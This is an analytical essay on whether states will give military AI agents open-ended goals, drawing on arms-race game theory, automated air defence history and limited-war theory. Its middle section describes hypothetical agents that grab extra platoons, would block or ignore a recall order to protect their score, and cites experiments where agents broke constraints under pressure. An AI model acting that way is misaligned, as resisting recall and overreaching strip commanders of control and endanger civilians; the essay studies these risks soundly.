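# Will States Want Military AI Agents Without Limits on Their Goals?

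## What it means for a military AI agent to have limits

A military AI agent is software that works out for itself how to reach a goal set by an armed force. The newest ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model plans a step, carries it out through tools its operators have connected (databases, sensors, drones), reads the result and plans again until it determines that it has reached the goal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They consider a system more agentic the less it depends on step-by-step instructions, on humans to carry out its actions, and on conditions its designers foresaw.

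Armed forces have started to acquire such systems. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network, whose agents will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic, 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.

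Governments that expect their rivals to field agents like these have to decide how tightly to limit their own. They could ask for an agent with an open-ended objective, meaning a goal with no level of success at which the agent may stop, such as "maximize our advantage." Or they could ask for agents that carry out bounded missions, which are tasks with a stated end point and set limits on targets, area, time, means and resources. Which kind of agent states will want is an open question, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating "limits" as one thing.

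### Five things a commander can limit

Suppose an AI agent controls a dozen reconnaissance drones. Its commander can limit its goal by giving it a task that ends, such as "photograph the three river crossings", rather than an open-ended one, such as "keep improving our picture of the enemy". The commander can also limit its means, for example by allowing cameras but forbidding jamming, and can restrict it to a set area and period. Limits on resources can cover computing power, money and extra copies of the agent, as well as drones and fuel. Finally, the commander can limit the agent's delegated authority, which is what it may do without asking a human first.

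Computer scientists who don't work on drones divide the subject in much the same way. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines an agent as something that pursues a goal under constraints of information, resources, authority and time.

Authority is the easiest of these limits to lose track of. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that tracks units across a theater of war and proposes reassignments. It proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and reassigning the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would file both under "reassign a unit" and might check only one. Richard and colleagues warn that such a system exercises whatever authority its tools make possible, whether or not a commander granted it. An order is therefore a weak limit if the software still permits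 what the order forbids.

### Autonomy and open-ended goals

A loitering munition is a weapon that circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives onto it. Suppose a crew launches one with forty minutes of battery into a ten-kilometer box, and its software reacts only to the signals of one type of radar. The munition selects a radar of that type and hits it without anyone approving the strike.

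US policy classifies this munition as an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Federation of American Scientists quoted this definition when the Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the current directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps it. The definition covers the authority to choose and attack targets, but not the weapon's goal. This munition's goal is about as narrow as a weapon's can be, and its mission ends when its battery runs out.

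A planning system of the kind Richard and colleagues describe receives a campaign objective and drafts courses of action over weeks. It remembers its earlier drafts, hands parts of the problem to subordinate agents (one for supply, one for strikes, one for intelligence collection) and shifts its priorities as the enemy moves, without waiting for instructions. It cannot fire weapons, but a general can ask it to find any route to victory, and that search has no natural end. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* reports that the best of the staff designs a research team tested with AI agents was one in which planning is never complete and the staff keeps producing options for the commander.

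An example from Davidovic falls between these two cases. An agent with the directive "maintain air superiority over sector 7" would generate its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and interception, and reorder them when a new radar track appeared. The sector describes the result the commander wants and does not restrict where the agent may act, although naming a place makes the order sound bounded. If an enemy airfield in sector 9 threatens superiority over sector 7, the goal itself does not rule out attacking it.

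| Limit | Munition sent after a radar | Agent told to maintain air superiority | Planning system asked for any route to victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One radar of a set type | No end point | No end point |
| Means | Dive and explode | Any tool it can reach | Written proposals |
| Area and time | A box on the map, forty minutes | One sector named, no end time | The whole campaign |
| Resources | One airframe, one battery | Whatever aircraft and sensors it can task | Computing power |
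| Delegated authority | Picks and strikes its target alone | Depends on its orders and its software | Advice only |

Public debate often confuses these cases. Just Security, an online journal of law and security, complained in July 2026 that writers routinely conflate the terms for different degrees of weapon autonomy, along with the newer phrase "agentic warfare". Diplomats have no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The American definition is under revision, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

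### Holding a bridge until noon

It would be convenient if a modest goal guaranteed modest behavior. It does not, and a small example shows why.

An officer puts an agent in charge of some platoons of ground robots and orders it to hold a bridge until noon. If the agent interprets the order in the ordinary way, it sets up an adequate defense, maintains it through the morning, and is done at noon. But suppose its designers built it to maximize its expected score, where the score is 1 if the bridge is in friendly hands at noon and 0 if it is not. The expected score is then the probability of holding the bridge. Suppose that probability is 99%, and each additional platoon halves the risk of losing. One more platoon raises the probability to 99.5%, a second raises it to 99.75%, and so on, without ever reaching 100%. Because there is always something to gain, the agent commits every platoon it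 has and then looks for other ways to raise the probability. It might take the neighboring unit's reserve, or flatten a village from which an attack could come.

The argument comes from *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017). Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, illustrated it with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the workshop when it has only one cauldron to fill. Bostrom (2012) made the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* with an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can keep counting and re-inspecting them as long as another check makes success slightly more certain. The noon deadline rules out some of this behavior, since nothing the agent does after noon changes who held the bridge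 at noon, but it doesn't prevent such behavior during the morning.

One way to limit an agent is to give it a threshold at which it can stop. If a 95% chance of success is good enough, the agent can leave the remaining platoons in camp. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) satisficing agents stop searching once they find an action above a set level of quality. A threshold allows the agent to stop, but it doesn't forbid an extravagant plan that also meets the threshold. Behavior can also change sharply below the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) cites studies of foraging animals, which tend to prefer unreliable food sources when they are falling short of what they need and reliable ones when they are not. An agent stuck at 80% with a 95% requirement might likewise start to gamble.

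Another way to limit the agent is to give it a penalty for the resources it uses. If the penalty for each platoon equals a tenth of a percentage point of safety, the agent sends three more platoons but not a fourth, which would add only about 0.06 points. This works as long as the formula covers everything that matters, including the village and the neighboring unit's reserve. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that a system that optimizes some variables will often push unconstrained ones to extreme values.

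Limits that do not depend on getting the goal right are therefore appealing. An agent that commands four platoons, cannot call on a fifth and has no artillery will do limited damage even if its goal is badly specified.

### Resources, survival and the recall order

The bridge agent seeks more platoons only because they would help it achieve its goal. Bostrom calls the general pattern instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Two such aims are acquiring resources and staying in operation, since an agent that no longer exists can do little for its goal. These two aims are the main reason open-ended goals worry people who study AI safety.

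The problem for an army appears when it tries to recall its agent. Headquarters agrees to a truce and orders the robots off the bridge. By the agent's score, obeying means near-certain failure, so it scores higher if the order never arrives or arrives garbled. The obvious fix is to rewrite the score so that the agent gets credit for withdrawing once a recall comes. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk at Stanford University, describes the problems with this fix. If withdrawing scores higher than holding the bridge, the agent has a reason to provoke a recall. If it scores lower, the agent has a reason to prevent one. If the designers balance the two exactly, the agent acts as though no recall will ever come and will let the radio link lapse. Soares said in 2017 that researchers had found no way of combining the two scores that avoided all these faults.

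This argument assumes an idealized agent that maximizes a score and understands its operators well enough to get around them. It does not fully apply to language-model agents, because nobody writes such a score into them and they pick up their habits in training. But an agent given a bounded mission can still exceed its limits in use. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted from their assigned goals under pressure or over long tasks, and benchmarks in which many leading models broke their constraints when the pressure to get results rose.

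### How armed forces already set limits

Officers have long limited their subordinates through rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where, against whom and how a unit may use force. They might allow a ship to fire on aircraft only inside a certain zone, and only after the aircraft show hostile intent. In the terms used above, these rules mostly restrict means, area, time and authority, and do not set the unit's goal.

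Many Western armies use mission command, the doctrine of telling subordinates the purpose and limits of an operation and leaving the method to them. Some buyers want to instruct machines in the same way. When the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit offered a $100 million prize in January 2026 for software to direct autonomous vehicles, it asked for plain-language commands expressing "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The last three leave room for limits on the agent. But a language model may not interpret "constraints" as a lieutenant would, and Davidovic argues that an agent reinterprets what the commander meant when it breaks an order into sub-goals.

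A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or options for humans to approve. It formally has no delegated authority, but Richard and colleagues point out that when officers approve nearly every recommendation, because the system is usually right or because approving has become routine, the system in effect makes the decisions. They suggest recording how often operators reject a proposal, and why.

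### Two expectations

Many people expect competition to remove these limits. They reason from the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. If a rival's agents act in seconds and look for every opening, an agent that waits for permission or stops at "good enough" appears to be a handicap. There is certainly pressure for speed. In June 2026, President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). But ordering faster adoption is different from ordering that AI agents pursue goals with no end point.

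The opposite expectation is that armed forces will insist on limits out of self-interest. Rulers and generals face a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to do what you want. They value predictability, meaning how well a system's own commanders can foresee what it will do in the conditions of use. They also face what nuclear planners call the always/never dilemma with their most dangerous weapons, which must always work when properly ordered and never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one of these requirements can make the other harder to meet. The difficulty of testing agents is another reason for limits. Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave in the field, but can support narrower ones, such as that an agent is trustworthy in one defined role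 and setting. They take the idea from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle, and they concede that a battlefield with an enemy on it is much harder to specify.

Both expectations could be right, but about different limits. Competition might push states to let agents do more without human approval while keeping their goals as narrow as the radar-hunting munition's.

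No study has put the question to governments directly, so the evidence is indirect. According to strategic theory, states have reasons to loosen limits in a race and to keep them in limited wars or when rulers fear losing control. The history of nuclear weapons, and of weapons that states gave up because they could not control them, shows how governments made similar choices. Military rules, the Pentagon's terms for its AI suppliers and proposals for national AI projects show what officials and their advisers ask for, though they may accept something different in a war. Surveys measure attitudes toward predictable and unpredictable machines, and simulations show what agents do when told to win. The use of autonomous weapons in recent wars, and of malware and AI agents in cyber operations, is the closest evidence to a test under pressure, though most of those systems had narrow goals to begin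 with.

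## The argument that rivalry and speed push states to loosen limits

People who expect states to loosen the limits on their military AI agents usually cite rivalry, speed, or both. The Pentagon said in a 2026 directive that "speed wins", and many proposals for national AI projects describe a race between countries. The reasoning about rivalry is much older than AI.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. No world government exists to enforce a promise not to misuse such a force, and today's leaders cannot bind their successors. So states that would all prefer to leave things as they are can end up arming against each other.

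Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built a line, that country would gain a military advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money, but that was still better than letting Russia build alone. The writer therefore favored building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

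### A game between two states

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, except that an agent may turn out to be dangerous to its owner. A simple game-theoretic model makes the argument precise.

Two rival states, Blue and Red, each choose between limited agents and open-ended ones. If only one side fields open-ended agents, it gains an advantage *a* and the other loses *a*. If both do, the advantages cancel out. Open-ended agents escape their owner's control with probability *p*. If they escape, the owner loses *D* and the rival loses a fraction of that, *sD*. For simplicity, limited agents never escape.

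If Red fields limited agents, Blue gets 0 by doing the same and *a* − *pD* by fielding open-ended ones. If Red fields open-ended agents, Blue gets −*a* − *psD* with limited agents, because it loses the advantage and may suffer from Red's accident, and −*pD* − *psD* with open-ended ones. Switching to open-ended agents is worth *a* − *pD* to Blue in both cases, so they are the better choice, whatever Red does, exactly when *a* is greater than *pD*. The fraction *s* doesn't affect this comparison because Blue's choice has no effect on whether Red's agents escape.

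Let *a* be 10, *D* be 100 and *s* be 0.5. The numbers are invented, but they show how the game behaves. Blue's results are:

| Blue fields | Red limited, *p* = 5% | Red open-ended, *p* = 5% | Red limited, *p* = 15% | Red open-ended, *p* = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited agents | 0 | −12.5 | 0 | −17.5 |
| Open-ended agents | +5 | −7.5 | −5 | −22.5 |

At 5%, Blue and Red each do better with open-ended agents whatever the other does, so each ends at −7.5 when both could have had 0 with limited agents. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly end up worse off than if they had cooperated. At 15%, each side does better with limited agents whatever the other does, so both hold back without a treaty.

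States stop fielding open-ended agents at 10%, and the trap is worst just below that. At 9% both states still field them, and each ends at −13.5. So a moderately dangerous agent can do more harm than a very dangerous one, because states will still use it.

### Beliefs about danger and advantage

Nobody knows *p*, so each government acts on its own estimate. If Red's officials estimate 5% and Blue's estimate 15%, Red fields open-ended agents and Blue does not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even officials who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the game, a government tolerates a 15% risk once *a* exceeds 15.

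A race may also raise *p* itself. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list race dynamics among the factors that worsen every other AI risk, because competitors feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately. A government that rushes deployment may therefore be relying on an estimate of *p* made before the rush increased it.

The estimate of *a* can be just as wrong. Jervis writes that before the First World War, most decision makers thought attacking was much easier than defending, and that whichever army moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. Generals could overrate open-ended agents in the same way.

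The quantity *a* measures the advantage of open-ended agents over limited agents, not the advantage of having AI at all. An air force with a thousand limited drones may easily defeat one that has none, but that doesn't show whether the drones would do better with open-ended goals. If open-ended agents fight no better than limited ones, *a* is zero, and even a tiny chance of losing control makes limited agents the better choice.

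### When losing costs more than winning pays

In this game, Blue's best choice is the same whatever Red does, so Blue never loosens its limits *because* Red has. But people who worry about arms races mostly have that kind of reaction in mind.

It comes from the assumption that a state loses exactly as much by falling behind as it gains by getting ahead. Suppose instead that it loses 20 by falling behind and still gains 10 by getting ahead, with *p* at 15%. If Red holds back, Blue should too, since it gets 0 by holding back and −5 by fielding open-ended agents. If Red fields them, Blue should copy Red, since it gets −22.5 by copying and −27.5 by holding back. Restraint and a race are now both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

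Jervis calls this kind of situation a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to chase a rabbit. He thinks the fear of being exploited, here a loss of 20, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive a bad surprise can wait to see what their rivals do.

Waiting works better if a state can tell what its rival has done. Jervis argues that the security dilemma weakens when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without alarming anyone. Some limits on AI agents are visible from outside, such as the range of a drone or the number of launchers. But an agent's goal is set in its software or in a typed instruction, and its owner can change it overnight. Red could inspect all of Blue's drones and still not know what Blue had told them to do. Threats of retaliation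 can sustain restraint between states that deal with each other repeatedly, but this is harder when neither can tell what goals the other has set.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game to study a larger decision. Two states choose whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and a catastrophe hurts both states. When the states regard a catastrophe as bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less than they fear the rival's lead, both race. In between, there is a region where each state would pause if it trusted the other to, as in the Stag Hunt. In another region, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a small chance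 to overtake.

In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe development and faster, riskier development over at least five rounds, and falling behind pushed them toward the risky choice. The players were individuals in a laboratory, though, and unlike governments they had no generals to consult or population to protect. By contrast, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a mathematical model of states competing over risky technologies, the laggard in a moderate rivalry leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader.

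### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that states can take more risks when they know how strong their rivals are.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival. At an enmity of 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster. If "safety level" is read as "how tightly a state limits its agents", the model covers much the same choice as the game above.

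Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team can catch up only by cutting its own level to zero, which makes disaster certain, so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it with a lower one and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If both teams knew the lead was 1 or more, the leader would take every precaution, so the danger comes from learning that the race is close.

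Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for three situations. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model. Whether it is safer to know about rivals or only about oneself depends on the case, as the two columns show. Knowing about rivals can be safer when enmity is low and capability matters little.

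In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, and find that public information is more dangerous than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In other races, states that discover they are far apart relax, which outweighs the harm when states discover they are close. They quote Einstein, who said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. War between AI agents probably involves a good deal of luck, which is a point in favor of openness.

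In the first game, with *p* at 5%, Blue is better off by 12.5 if it can persuade Red to hold back. Blue therefore has a strong reason to tell Red that open-ended agents are dangerous, which gives Red a reason to doubt the warning. Proof would help, but it can also lead a rival to speed up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this effect with two AI laboratories. A verified warning shows the competitor that the hazard is real, but it also suggests that the laboratory giving the warning is advanced enough to have found it. In the model, the competitor speeds up only when the evidence of progress outweighs the evidence of danger. The model concerns companies, but an army that published its accidents with AI agents would also give its rivals evidence of both.

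### Eighty-three seconds

The argument from speed does not depend on anyone's beliefs about accidents. Some attacks arrive too fast for people to make every decision.

An anti-ship missile that flies just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. If a ship's radar first detects one at 25 kilometers, the missile arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 29 seconds at 850 meters per second. In that time the crew must notice the missile, decide that it is hostile, and fire early enough to intercept it.

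The last defense on many warships is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* puts the gun's range at a couple of miles and the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles at half a mile to a mile per second. Such a missile crosses that range in two to four seconds. Phalanx therefore works by itself once the crew has switched it on. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages incoming missiles, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. *Last line of defense*, published by its manufacturer, RTX, credits Phalanx with stopping a Houthi cruise missile that was seconds from hitting the destroyer USS *Gravely*.

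The Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, both longer-range air defense systems, let their crews choose how much to automate. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares their settings. Operators of either system can identify every radar track themselves, or let the computer do it from the track's location, speed and electronic emissions. They can have the computer pick out threats and personally give the order to fire, or let the system fire at anything that meets set parameters unless a human stops it.

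These automatic modes are decades old, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) cites all three systems as evidence that autonomous weapons are not new. In each case, officers gave the machine more authority but left its other limits in place. Phalanx is built for one job, stays in a fixed position on a ship and has a range of a couple of miles. Faster incoming missiles gave the Navy no reason to assign it a broad goal such as "maximize the fleet's advantage".

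### How Patriot shot down friendly aircraft

Giving a weapon system authority to act can be dangerous even when its goal isn't open-ended. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. According to FlightGlobal, a missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado on March 22, and another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the problem to the system's origins. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of the contractor's engineers that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been a target. Patriot covers lower, busier skies, and when the Army first fielded it, it advised against using the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf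 War, Patriot crews had to defend against Iraq's Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a human to take part in each, so crews switched to automatic. Patriot seemed to work, and the Army came to rely on it.

Over thirty days in 2003, Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. With that many flights, even a very rare error was likely to hit a friendly aircraft. The panel found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel also judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since none of the nine missiles did any damage.

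The second shootdown shows how hard it is to take back only part of the authority given to an automated system. Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, batteries left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take another look before anything fired. On April 2 electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode and had a target, it fired once the launchers were ready.

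Analysts disagree about how much the automatic mode was to blame. *Machine Failing* (2024) blames a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors during Patriot's development. CSET notes that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong target. Human control also failed to prevent a mistake in the Navy, whose doctrine for Aegis favors human decisions. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, under great stress, reported a descending military aircraft.

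The Army first reacted to Patriot's friendly fire problems by favoring more human control. An Army briefing recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design. Speed is therefore a strong argument for automatic fire when many missiles arrive at once, but a weak one when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

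### Flash war

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) warned of a "flash war" between two sides with fast machines. The name recalls the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped send US share prices plunging, and most of the loss reversed within the hour. Autonomous weapons that react to each other could escalate a clash just as quickly, before any human understood what was going on, and nobody can halt a war on behalf of both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

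Suppose Blue's drones have orders to destroy any device that jams them, and Red's have orders to strike the launch site of any drone that destroys a jammer. One of Blue's drones falsely detects jamming, much as Patriot falsely detected a missile, and destroys a Red transmitter. Red's drones then strike the launch site on Blue's coast. If Blue has a similar rule about attacks on its coast, the exchange continues. Apart from the one false detection, every machine carries out its narrow task correctly. A rule that no drone may strike targets on land without human approval would have prevented the escalation, but closed-ended goals would not have.

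Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *The Agentic Database and Military Command* that AI agents built for speed can fall into cycles of action and reaction that escalate beyond human control, especially when an adversary also has such systems. They see the ability to slow things down as part of a human commander's value.

Fighting with ships and tanks moves much more slowly than share prices. Drones have to fly to their targets and launchers run out of missiles, which gives people time to step in. Cyber operations may not allow that time, because a counterattack can take less than a second. Purely defensive systems are unlikely to set off such a chain reaction. Phalanx, for example, fires only at what comes close to its ship.

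Another reply is that a state can lose control of a skirmish without losing control of a war. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A president whose drones have exchanged fire with a rival's for two minutes can still call the rival and order a ceasefire. Whether that works depends on whether the drones obey and the rival believes the exchange was an accident.

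If reacting first brings a large advantage, the flash-war argument supports the prediction that states will hand war over to machines. Otherwise it supports the opposite prediction, because a government that takes the danger seriously will raise its estimate of the harm uncontrolled agents could do to it, and in the two-state game greater harm favors restraint.

### Authority or goals

Speed gives states a strong reason to let machines act without human approval, but a much weaker reason to remove the end point from the machines' goals. Suppose that in the two-state game, 9 of the advantage of 10 comes from permission to act at machine speed and only 1 from the open-ended goal. A state can then gain the 9 by using fast agents on bounded missions. Making the goal open-ended would add only 1, and with *D* at 100, an added 1% chance of losing control is enough to cancel that out.

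The split of 9 to 1 is a guess, but missile defense suggests that it isn't absurd, at least for tasks where the threat is specified in advance. Planning a campaign is harder to divide up. Chin and colleagues describe control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and they list too little reaction time as one way to lose it. Phalanx runs this loop itself to meet a goal that officers set. But if the situation changes faster than a commander can issue new tasks, narrow tasks go out of date. The commander then has a reason to give a broader order, such as maintaining air superiority over a sector, and let the agent set its own sub-goals.

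The need for speed can therefore lead states to broaden an agent's goals as well as its authority, but a broad goal can still have an end point. An agent ordered to keep enemy aircraft out of sector 7 until 6 p.m. can react in milliseconds, but at 6 p.m. it has to stop or get a new order.

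## The argument from limited war

An agent that stops at a set time, such as 6 p.m., suits a government that wants something less than its enemy's total defeat. Two states fighting over an island or a border may both prefer a settlement to a longer war. Theorists of limited war concluded that governments in this position need forces they can hold back. If the theorists are right, states have a reason to limit their AI agents even if the agents never malfunction.

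### War in theory and war as fought

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz begins *On War* (1832) with war as a pure idea, in which each side uses force to impose its will on the other. Nothing in this idea limits how much force either side uses. If one side uses less than it could, the other gains by using more. Neither is safe until it has disarmed the other, so each keeps increasing its effort to outdo its opponent. An AI agent told to maximize its side's advantage would act exactly as this reasoning describes.

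Clausewitz then explains why most real wars look so different. Real wars consist of many blows spread over time, and the loser can hope to recover later, so neither side has to stake everything at once. Above all, governments fight for political purposes, and they should make peace once a war demands more sacrifice than its purpose is worth. In a later chapter, *Absolute and Real War*, he writes that nobody should start a war without saying what it is meant to attain. That purpose determines the means and the effort, and its influence reaches "down to the smallest organ of action".

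He did not think every purpose was modest, and he thought Napoleon's wars had come close to the pure idea of war. He claimed that effort should match purpose, so he did not advise restraint for a government that wants to destroy its enemy.

### Why nuclear rivals hold back

Robert Osgood, an American political scientist, applied this reasoning to the Cold War in *Limited War* (1957). He defined a limited war as one fought for concrete objectives that do not demand a country's utmost effort and that a negotiated settlement can accommodate. He thought Americans were bad at such wars because they tended to stay out of a war as long as they could and then fight it as a crusade. A crusade against the Soviet Union could lead to nuclear destruction, and few people would believe a threat to start one over a minor border attack. A country that could fight only all-out wars would have to either give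 way or risk its own survival.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how enemies who hardly talk to each other can still agree on limits. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Their answers matched because some places and times stand out. Schelling argued that limits in war work the same way. Both sides can recognize a river or a border as a stopping place, and "no gas" is a clearer rule than "a little gas", which leaves open how much and where.

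Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) distinguishes taking something by force from making an enemy hand it over. To make the enemy hand it over, a state threatens damage it has not yet done. A state that has destroyed a city can no longer threaten to destroy it, which is why much of an army's bargaining power lies in the force it holds in reserve. An agent with an open-ended objective would use that reserve whenever doing so improved its side's position, unless it understood the bargaining as well as the fighting.

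### Korea, 1950–51

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By October, a US-led United Nations force under General Douglas MacArthur had driven the invaders back across the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two countries. President Harry Truman's administration then expanded its aim from saving South Korea to uniting the peninsula, but still limited how MacArthur could pursue it. He could not bomb China, and when he wanted to destroy the bridges over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed him to bomb only their Korean ends.

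MacArthur also had instructions to keep non-Korean ground troops out of the provinces along the Chinese border. In late October he lifted that restriction himself, citing military necessity and a broader instruction from Defense Secretary George Marshall to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" north of the parallel. The Miller Center's *Truman relieves MacArthur of command* describes him advancing quickly toward the border despite orders to be cautious. China attacked in force in November and drove his army back into South Korea. Historians disagree about whether a halt farther south would have kept China out.

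In his *Farewell Address to Congress*, given after his dismissal, MacArthur (1951) argued for widening the war, saying that "in war there is no substitute for victory." He called for a tighter economic blockade of China, a naval blockade of its coast, reconnaissance flights over its coast and Manchuria, and an end to restrictions on the Chinese Nationalist forces on Formosa, now Taiwan. He also saw a military need to end the enemy's protection north of the Yalu, but he ruled out sending American ground troops into mainland China. He argued that without the measures he proposed and with no major reinforcements, his army could hope only for an indecisive campaign with constant losses, and that appeasing China would lead to a bloodier war later.

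In his *Radio Address on Korea*, on the night he announced MacArthur's dismissal, Truman (1951) told the country, "We are trying to prevent a third world war." China was allied with the Soviet Union, which had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and an American army tied down in Asia could not defend Europe. Teaching American History's *General Douglas MacArthur Defends His Conduct in the War in Korea* adds that forcing the Chinese out of Korea would certainly prolong the war and cost more American lives.

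MacArthur answered that China was already fighting with all the power it could commit, and that the Soviets would attack when the balance of forces favored them, whatever the United States did in Korea. The first claim was doubtful. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in a closed hearing that the enemy had not used its aircraft against UN front-line troops, Korean ports or American bases in Japan. The United States was therefore getting something in return for leaving Manchuria alone, much as Schelling's theory predicts. Nobody can check the second claim, because it concerns a war that did not happen.

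Truman and MacArthur broke over a peace offer. The documents that the Truman Library (1951) published with the dismissal order show the sequence. On March 20, 1951, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that the president was about to announce that the UN was ready to discuss a settlement. On March 24 the *New York Times* printed a statement in which MacArthur dwelt on China's military weakness, offered to meet the enemy commander, and raised the prospect of attacks on China itself. Truman dropped his announcement. On April 5 a Republican congressman published a letter in which MacArthur wrote of meeting force with "maximum counter force", and six days later Truman dismissed MacArthur. Truman wrote that commanders "must be governed by the policies and directives issued to them".

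MacArthur's formal offense was making public statements without clearing them first, so his dismissal is better evidence about bargaining than about obedience on the battlefield. His statements alone had spoiled an offer to the enemy, and Truman accepted a severe political backlash at home to remove him.

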